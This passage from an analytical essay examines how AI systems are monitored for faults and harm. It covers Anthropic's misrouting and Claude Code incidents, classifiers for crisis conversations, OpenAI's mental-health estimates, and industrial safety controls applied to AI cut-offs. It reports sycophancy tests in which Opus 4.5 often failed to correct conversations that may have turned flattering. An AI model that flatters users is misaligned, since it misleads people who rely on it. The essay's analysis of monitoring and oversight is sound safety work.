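Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also blames noisy evaluations. Suppose, for example, that Claude normally gets 80% of benchmark questions right but only 50% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall score falls by 0.24 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points. The company would need around 220,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, even if it knew the normal score exactly. If 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the score would fall by 4.8 points and 1,000 questions would be plenty, provided that test requests were routed the same way as customers' requests.

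A count of short requests arriving at the long-input servers should have shown the routing error within hours. Such a count is operational telemetry and would have been easier to collect than measurements of the chatbot's answers.

Users did notice, but their reports were confusing. On Anthropic's own service, what a user could encounter depended on the model and the day:

| Model | August 10 | August 27 | September 3 |
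|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | A little misrouting | Misrouting and corrupted text | Much more misrouting |
| Opus 4.1 | None of the three faults | Corrupted text | None of the three faults |
| Haiku 3.5 | None of the three faults | Compiler fault | Compiler fault |

On September 3, an Opus 4.1 user could have correctly reported that the problem was over, while a Sonnet 4 user reported that it was worse than ever. Sonnet 4 users on Amazon's cloud service would have noticed almost nothing, since misrouting there peaked at 0.18%. These reports would have seemed contradictory to anyone who assumed a single cause. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's server change because the change was routine. Sorting the complaints by model, platform and date, and comparing them with a list of recent changes, would have made the connection easier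 to see.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers knew that people were unhappy but often couldn't see the answers that had caused it. Removing the limits would have sped up the repair but reduced the privacy of everyone whose conversations were fine. It is better to let users submit bad conversations themselves, which Anthropic asked them to do with a thumbs-down or a reporting command.

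The company also switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, accepting a small loss of speed. It added a check for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive tests, and said it would run tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Anthropic marked the problem as resolved on September 17 in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

### Another three faults in 2026

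Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced another month of complaints to three separate changes, this time in the Claude Code product and related tools:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make answers faster. It reversed this on April 7 after users objected.
- On March 26, it released a change that should have deleted Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every turn, so Claude kept working with little record of why it had made earlier choices. The fix came on April 10.
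- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, after weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later included one with a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

The change to the default was a deliberate trade-off, and tests had already shown slightly worse results at medium effort. The deletion bug is more troubling because it got past code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and staff were using different builds from the public, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). Continuous testing on customer systems, which Anthropic had promised in 2025, would not have caught the bug unless a test left a session idle and then resumed it.

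This time, outsiders had measurements as well as complaints. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. InfoQ reports that the symptoms she described closely match the post-mortem, though the post-mortem doesn't confirm all her claims. Anthropic responded by testing each change to the standing instructions more widely, releasing changes gradually, and promising that more of its staff would use the public version.

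### Looking for harm in conversations

A person whom a chatbot has encouraged in a delusion may not complain, so developers also search conversations for signs of harm. The most direct tool is a classifier, a smaller AI model that scans messages as they arrive. In December 2025, Anthropic described one that looks for possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and displays a banner with sources of help. For teenagers' accounts that are linked to a parent's, OpenAI also uses trained human reviewers, and it may notify the parents if its system and the reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm (OpenAI, 2025).

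Some risks don't appear in any single message. A user might ask about sleeping pills one day and say goodbye to a friend the next. OpenAI has introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, but so far they cover just self-harm and harm to others. Anthropic's tests also suggest that single messages are easier to handle than longer conversations. Its Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer test conversations on the subject.

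Results from sycophancy tests differ even more. In an automated audit, Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower for sycophancy than its predecessor, Opus 4.1. But when Anthropic gave it real conversations from older models to continue, some of which had probably become sycophantic, it corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks there is a trade-off with warmth, because testers sometimes found Haiku's objections excessive. The 10% is hard to interpret because Anthropic hadn't selected conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction. Even so, publishing only the audit would have made Opus 4.5 look much better.

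Anthropic studies use more broadly, without staff reading people's chats, by having Claude read a sample of conversations and answer fixed questions about each. Software groups similar answers, Claude describes each group, and the system drops groups with too few users. In an earlier analysis with Clio, a similar tool, Anthropic found that Claude resisted the user's requests in less than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations. The percentage alone doesn't show whether most requests were reasonable or Claude was too agreeable.

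Such summaries can include false problems and omit rare harms. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when nothing went wrong, as *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (Anthropic, 2026) warns. The privacy rule that drops small groups can also remove rare harms. If a dangerous pattern occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 250,000 contains about 25 cases, possibly spread over several groups. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will protect users better but make rare harms harder to find.

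### When most flagged conversations are false alarms

Rare conditions also cause trouble for classifiers. Suppose 100 of a million conversations show signs of a mental health emergency, and a very good classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of an emergency | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No such signs | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
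| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are right, or about 8%. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations with signs of an emergency, *s* the share of those that the classifier detects, and *f* its false-alarm rate,

share of flags that are right = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.009% for half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity. The developer could raise the threshold for a flag, but then the classifier would miss more people in danger.

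Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. Showing a helpline number to 1,000 people who don't need it does little harm, but wrongly telling 1,000 families that a relative may be suicidal would do much more. Having a trained person read each flagged conversation before anyone contacts the family prevents most of those errors, but strangers then read 1,000 private conversations by people who were not in crisis.

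The ten missed cases are even harder to find. They are among 998,910 unflagged conversations, so reviewers would have to read about 100,000 of those to find one.

### OpenAI's estimates for a week of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, estimated how common such conversations were. The last column applies its percentages to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

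| What the conversation may show | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row. The 560,000 is an estimate of how many people showed possible signs in what they wrote, whether or not they wanted help. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* instead described them as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. The estimate is not a count of diagnoses, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, which would require a comparison with similar people who don't use it.

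OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially and that small differences in measurement have a large effect. The example of a million conversations shows why. If a developer knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct the share of flagged conversations for false alarms and misses:

estimated share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With 0.109% flagged and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this gives the true figure of one in 10,000. If the developer believed the false-alarm rate was 0.09%, the same flags would give 2.1 in 10,000, so an error of 0.01 percentage points would more than double the estimate.

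OpenAI also reported that its October model handled these conversations better, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. For psychosis, mania and related problems, it estimated that unsatisfactory responses had fallen by 65% in real use. Clinicians who read answers to difficult test conversations found 39% fewer unsatisfactory responses than with GPT-4o. An automated grader rated 92% of responses satisfactory, up from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5, which is an 89% drop in unsatisfactory responses. The three figures come from different conversations and comparisons, so they don't contradict each other, but quoting only one would be misleading. Even the best available labels are uncertain, because clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

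### Whether outsiders can check the figures

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the rate OpenAI published in October 2025, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Outsiders cannot confirm that rate from the October publication, which included neither the conversations nor the classifier's error rates.

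Outsiders can test how a chatbot behaves. Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that reviews technology for families, used test accounts representing teenagers and found that Claude offered crisis resources and stayed on the subject when testers tried to change it. Anthropic has released Petri, a version of its automated audit tool that anyone can use to compare models for sycophancy. Such tests can reveal a dangerous response but not how many real users receive one.

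Anthropic went further in a pilot that began in February 2026. Researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, each chose questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 real conversations. They could publish unflattering results, and Anthropic released the same data to the public. But the researchers received only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic had the final say over what to share, and it removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups, mostly to avoid revealing how people got around its safeguards. The sample also left out business customers.

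The researchers could first try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare summaries with the originals. For Claude's users, they had to trust Claude's reading of the conversations. An independent team of clinicians could check that reading on Anthropic's premises, using conversations from users who had consented, and publish only the error rates. But people in a crisis may be less likely to consent, so the error rates for them would be the least certain.

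## Is monitoring an engineering control?

However good the measurements of a chatbot or a sepsis model become, somebody still has to read them and act. Safety engineers distrust arrangements like that. They rank ways of protecting people partly by how little each one depends on anybody's attention, and they call the ranking the hierarchy of controls. The version in CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency, has five levels, with the most effective at the top:

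| Level | What it does | In a workplace | For an AI tool that suggests drug doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard | Stop using a toxic chemical | Don't use the tool |
| Substitution | Replaces the hazard with something safer | Plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink | Use a printed dosing table |
| Engineering controls | Keep the hazard away from people | Barriers, ventilation | Software that blocks any dose above a limit |
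| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Training, job rotation | A monthly review of errors |
| Protective equipment | Shields the person exposed | Respirator, hard hat | No close equivalent |

According to the CDC, the best engineering controls block the hazard at its source, require very little of the user, and can't easily be tampered with. *Identifying Hazard Control Options*, a worksheet from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, lists alarms such as smoke detectors, horns and computer messages as administrative controls rather than engineering controls, because they only warn people. A dashboard that displays a model's accuracy would also be an administrative control.

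The boundary between warnings and engineering controls is less sharp than the table suggests. The worksheet's general list includes mirrors under warnings, but its example of a warehouse with forklifts puts mirrors and motion alarms under engineering controls.

### The gauge and the safety valve

A compressed-air tank illustrates the difference. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require each tank to have a pressure gauge in plain view and at least one spring-loaded safety valve. The valves must release air fast enough that the pressure never exceeds the tank's maximum by more than 10%.

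In normal use, a control loop keeps the tank's pressure steady. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides such loops into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Suppose the tank's maximum is 10 bar and the operator chooses a set point of 8 bar. A sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares it with the set point, and a switch starts or stops the compressor. The sensor then measures the new pressure, and the loop repeats. If the sensor sticks at 7 bar, the controller keeps the compressor running and the pressure climbs.

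The safety valve is a second loop, contained in a single part. A spring holds a disc over an opening in the tank. If the disc has an area of 5 square centimetres, air at 10 bar pushes on it with a force of

force = pressure × area = 1,000,000 Pa × 0.0005 m² = 500 N

If a safety valve's spring is set to hold 500 newtons, it gives way above that force, and air escapes until the pressure drops. The valve shares nothing with the stuck sensor, and it works even if nobody is in the room. The rest of the rule, in FindLaw's *Air receivers*, is that no other valve may sit between the tank and its safety valve, nobody should be able to disable the safety valve easily, and the owner has to test it regularly.

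A worker who watches the gauge and turns off the compressor also completes a control loop, but the decision and the intervention both depend on her. Most monitoring in hospitals and banks works this way. Chin and colleagues list ways each part of a loop can fail, including indicators that lag behind events, decision-makers who can't decide, and actions that come at the wrong time. A sepsis dashboard can fail in all three ways even when its software works correctly.

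### How much an alarm is worth

Engineers quantify the worker's reliability. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant typically fails to take the right action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may fall to one in a hundred. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, from the American chemical engineers' society AIChE, notes that engineers disagree about how much risk reduction to credit to an alarm, because people are unreliable in a way that a relief valve is not.

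Even the one-in-ten figure applies only under certain conditions. Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of training slides, gives credit for an operator's response only if an alarm prompts it (a reading on a display isn't enough), somebody is always there to notice the alarm, that person has a procedure and training, and about 20 minutes remain before the situation becomes dangerous. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert on a staffed ward might meet those conditions, but a data scientist who opens a chart once a quarter does not.

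An automatic cut-off is much more like the safety valve. HSE describes two kinds. A trip shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a set point, and an interlock prevents a dangerous action from starting. The intensive care model in Bern, which gave falsely low scores when a patient's last lactate test was old, could have had an interlock that withheld the score once the test was more than, say, 12 hours old. Clinicians would then have seen a message explaining why there was no score, and their own judgment would have been the fallback, the arrangement that takes over when a system stops.

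### Layers of protection

The analogy with industrial safety is strongest when nobody relies on a single safeguard. John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York apply layers of protection to AI in the white paper *AI Guardrails*. The university's announcement, *New white paper* (2024), raises the question of whether the popular idea of "guardrails" is too simple, and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, especially in general-purpose AI.

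In a chemical plant, engineers estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply by the chance that each layer fails when called upon:

accident frequency = frequency of the initial fault × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × …

The Purdue slides work through a distillation column whose pressure controller malfunctions once in ten years. A relief valve fails to open one time in 100, so the column would explode about once in 1,000 years. If the company will tolerate one explosion in 100,000 years, it has to reduce the risk by another factor of 100. The operator gets no credit for reducing the risk in this example. The valve figure is a planning value. An AIChE table also uses 0.01 but gives a range of 0.1 to 0.00001 from the literature and industry.

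Layering is attractive for AI because several mediocre safeguards can add up to a good one. Suppose an AI tool suggests a dangerous dose 100 times a year. A dose limit in the software stops 90 of them, and a pharmacist stops nine of the remaining ten, so one reaches a patient. Each layer misses a tenth of the dangerous doses that reach it, but together they stop 99 of the 100 without any change to the AI itself.

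The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. If five of the 100 dangerous doses come from a wrong body weight in the patient's record, and both the software and the pharmacist rely on that record, all five get through. The five networks that checked a brain-haemorrhage tool had this weakness too, because they could all miss the same faint bleed.

The slides also require each layer to be designed for the particular hazard, to cut the risk at least tenfold, and to be open to audit. The brain-haemorrhage monitor sent back only about a fifth of the bleeds that the tool had missed, far short of the nine in ten needed for a tenfold cut. An engineer would therefore not count it as a layer of protection, although it may still be worth having.

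Tracking a model's calibration from month to month isn't a layer in this sense either, because it doesn't stop any single wrong prediction from reaching a patient. It has more in common with preventive maintenance, which the slides tell engineers not to count as a layer. But maintenance determines how far anyone can trust the layers. If a safety valve seizes up unnoticed at a rate of λ per year, and the owner tests it every *T* years, the chance that it is broken when the pressure rises is roughly

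*P* ≈ λ*T* / 2

If a valve seizes once in 50 years on average, the chance that it fails when needed is 1% with yearly tests and about 10% with a test every ten years. The same reasoning applies to an automatic cut-off in a hospital's software, which could stop working after an update without anyone noticing. Staff could enter a deliberately outdated test result once a month and check that the software shows no score.

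So monitoring is important in McDermid and colleagues' approach, but mostly for keeping the barriers working and showing where one is missing.

### What hospitals choose when they copy industry

Hospitals mostly choose administrative controls even when they set out to learn from safer industries. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) examines teams in four hospitals of Britain's National Health Service between 2014 and 2016. The teams had training in industrial methods for finding hazards before anyone got hurt. Two worked on medication errors, one on sepsis and one on blood clots.

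Together they planned 42 controls. One was a substitution, in which a standard pump replaced three different devices for preventing clots. Six were engineering controls, and the other 35 were administrative, such as training, clearer roles and a trolley stocked for sepsis. Two of these 35 came under cross-checking and safety monitoring. In one example, a ward pharmacist checks patients' medicine lists and discusses any error with the person responsible.

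One of the six engineering controls was software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it. The software can guarantee that a check happens, but the quality of the check still depends on the pharmacist. Many AI safeguards that require a human to approve each output have the same limit.

Liberati and colleagues suspect that the hierarchy may be the wrong tool, though another reading is that hospitals are bad at designing controls. The hierarchy puts a dull lecture and a realistic simulation in the same weak category, "training". It ranks controls without regard to whether they fit the hazard, although training may well be the best remedy if staff don't know how to carry out a procedure. It also leaves out the support that makes a control work in practice, such as backing from managers and respected clinicians. THIS Institute, the researchers' own centre, adds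 in its summary, *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, that removing all reliance on human behaviour would be very difficult in healthcare and would create new risks.

These doubts are reasonable, but the study classified what the teams planned and did not measure how much harm each control prevented, so it can't show whether the 35 administrative controls were weak or strong. Its second and third objections do apply to AI. A dashboard watched by a doctor who can suspend the tool may protect patients better than an automatic cut-off tied to the wrong measurement. These objections don't justify a dashboard without such a doctor, because it would lack the organisational support that Liberati and colleagues consider essential.

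### Five conditions for a working cut-off

The safety valve can do without an attentive worker because the tank meets five conditions. AI systems meet some of them in some places:

| Condition | The air tank | An AI case that comes close | An AI case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity tied to harm | Pressure, which bursts the tank | Fentanyl missing from a medicine cabinet | Missing inputs in Kopanitsa's study, which accompanied worse calibration but need not hurt anyone |
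| An agreed limit | The tank's maximum pressure | The law against passing a stopped school bus | A stability index of 0.25 for credit scores, a rule of thumb |
| A sensor independent of the system | The valve's own spring | A radiologist who reads the scan without the tool's answer | A radiologist who has already seen the answer |
| A means of intervening | The valve lets air out | OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o | A rented language model whose old version the provider has withdrawn |
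| A response faster than the damage | The valve opens before the tank bursts | Withholding a score that rests on an old blood test | Loan defaults that take a year to appear |

The table also doesn't show that tank pressure is easier to interpret than a sepsis model's AUROC. Higher pressure is always more dangerous, but AUROC can fall either because the model has got worse or because its alerts are preventing sepsis. A cut-off based on AUROC could therefore switch off a model because it was helping.

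Independence is more a matter of design, and designers of large machines work hard to achieve it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. One system runs the detector day to day, and a separate safety system with its own redundancy can override it and put the equipment into a safe state. By comparison, a chatbot that rates the safety of its own answers is a poor safeguard, because whatever led it to a bad answer may also lead it to rate that answer as safe.

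Even a well-built engineering control protects only against hazards that somebody foresaw. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov writes that the flow was far greater than the worst case in an earlier risk analysis, and engineers had to revise both the analysis and the protection. Similarly, a dose limit can't catch a normal dose of the wrong drug. Broad monitoring is valuable here because it may reveal a kind of harm that nobody has built a barrier against.

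Safeguards that check one case at a time can meet all five conditions. The dose limit does, and so does the rule about old blood tests, if someone has shown how old is too old. However, safeguards against a failure spread over many cases cannot meet the last condition, for a statistical reason.

### How long a diffuse failure takes to detect

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool on 500 patients a week, and 1% of them, an average of five a week, come to harm. If a fault raises the rate to 1.2%, the average becomes six. But chance alone commonly moves the weekly count up or down by two, so a week with six harmed patients is almost no evidence of a fault.

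To detect the rise, the hospital has to compare a long period before the fault with a long period after it. The number of cases it needs in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of harm before and after the rise. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases.

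| Rise in the rate of harm | Cases in each period | Weeks at 500 cases a week | Extra patients harmed in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 5 | 23 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 15 | 39 |
| 1% to 1.2% | 42,600 | 85 | 85 |

In the last column, the smallest fault harms the most people before the hospital can expect to detect it. Under the formula, halving the size of the rise roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it, so about twice as many people are harmed in the meantime. A safety valve has the opposite property, because a small excess of pressure does less damage than a large one and the valve opens just as promptly.

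These assumptions are also favourable, because they require someone to record every harm correctly and at once. A real hospital would have to add the label delay. Even after 85 weeks, there is still a one-in-five chance that the test finds nothing. With a very long record from before the fault, the hospital would know the old rate almost exactly and would need about 20,500 new cases, or 41 weeks. That is still far too slow for an emergency cut-off.

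The evidence doesn't exist until the hospital has seen enough patients, so more diligent staff can't shorten the wait. The hospital can shorten it by finding more patients, looking at the right ones, or looking more often.

### Pooling sites

If 20 hospitals each treat 500 patients a week with the same tool, together they collect 42,600 cases in just over four weeks. About 85 extra patients across all the hospitals still come to harm in that time. If each hospital waited 85 weeks for its own result, the total would be about 1,700.

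But pooling hides a local fault. If the rate doubles from 1% to 2% at one of the 20 hospitals, the pooled rate rises only to 1.05%. Detecting that rise would take about 636,000 cases, or 64 weeks, although the affected hospital could have found the problem on its own in five weeks.

A change in which hospitals take part can also look like a fault. Suppose a trauma centre where 5% of patients come to harm joins the other 20 hospitals. It adds 25 cases of harm a week to their 100, and the pooled rate rises from 1% to 1.19% even though no hospital's own rate has risen. Analysts can prevent this by comparing each hospital with its own past before combining the differences.

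### Checking subgroups

A fault may affect only some patients, such as the very old. Suppose they make up a tenth of cases and their rate of harm doubles from 1% to 2%, while everyone else's stays at 1%. The overall rate rises to 1.1%, and the hospital would need about 163,000 cases, or more than six years, to detect the change. If the hospital checked the very old separately, at 50 cases a week, it would detect the rise in about 46 weeks.

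But the hospital doesn't know in advance which group will be affected. If it checks ten groups and divides the 5% significance level among them to limit false alarms, it needs about 3,900 cases per group, and the wait grows from 46 weeks to 79. The hospital would do better to check a few groups it has a specific reason to worry about, such as patients who were rare in the model's training data.

### Looking before the end

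Hospitals will want to look at the data before 85 weeks have passed, but repeated looks create more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a hospital that uses the tool compares its results with those of a similar hospital that doesn't, and both have 500 cases a week and the same 1% rate of harm. If analysts test the difference at the 5% level five times at even intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

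Sequential tests allow for this. Pocock's design, which is common in clinical trials, uses a significance level of about 1.6% at each of the five looks, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5%. To keep its 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.2%, the comparison must be able to run for about 105 weeks instead of 85. But it can detect a large fault much sooner, and a rise to 2% would almost certainly show up at the first look, after 21 weeks.

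That is still much longer than the five weeks a test designed to detect a doubling would need. The analysts could look more often in the first months, but each look would then need a stricter significance level. They have to decide which faults they most want to catch, because no design is quickest for all of them.

### The harm of switching off a useful system

A false alarm does little harm if someone only has to look at a chart, but it can injure people if it switches off a tool that was helping them. Suppose 1% of patients come to harm with a working tool, 1.4% without it, and 2% with a faulty version. An alarm goes off, and the hospital will treat 2,000 patients during the four-week investigation.

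| | The tool is fine | The tool is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it on | 20 harmed | 40 harmed |
| Switch it off | 28 harmed | 28 harmed |

Switching off a good tool harms eight extra patients, and leaving on a faulty one harms 12. If *q* is the probability that the alarm is right, switching off is better when

12*q* > 8(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above 40%.

Many alarms won't reach that level. Suppose the tool is faulty in 20 of 1,000 tests. With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the tests would detect 16 of those faults and raise 49 false alarms in the other 980. Only about a quarter of the alarms would be right, so an automatic cut-off would do more harm than good on average. If the hospital repeats the test on fresh cases and the alarm goes off again, the probability that the tool is faulty rises to about 84%. However, a faulty tool would stay in use while the hospital repeats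 the test.

The result is different if the alarm is right but the fault is small. If the rate of harm rises from 1% to 1.2%, it is still lower than the 1.4% without the tool. Switching the tool off for four weeks would harm four more patients than leaving it on, so the hospital should keep using it during the repair. The set point for a cut-off should therefore depend on how well the fallback performs, not just on how far the tool has declined from its own past performance. Hospitals usually don't know how well the fallback performs, as with the sepsis alerts.

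An automatic cut-off is the better choice when a mistake would be severe and a good fallback is available. Blocking an apparent tenfold overdose delays a doctor by a minute if the dose turns out to be intended. But patients could die if a cut-off disables the only tool that warns an understaffed ward when they are deteriorating.

Fallbacks create new hazards. The CDC advises comparing the new risks of any substitute with the original ones, and OSHA's worksheet has a column for the new hazards that each control creates. Replacing forklifts with hand trucks, for example, strains workers' muscles. If an AI triage tool shuts down, the nurses who take over may be out of practice, or there may be too few of them.

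The timing of the switch also matters. Sakharov argues that safety at the collider depends on the path between states as well as on the states themselves. A robotaxi is safe when parked, but not if it stops on a railway crossing because its software has detected a fault. A hospital that can manage without its triage tool on a weekday morning may not manage at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

HSE advises that a trip should not reset itself without good reason. This is sound advice for AI too, because a tool that restarted whenever the weekly rate of harm dropped below the limit would soon do so by chance, with the fault still there.
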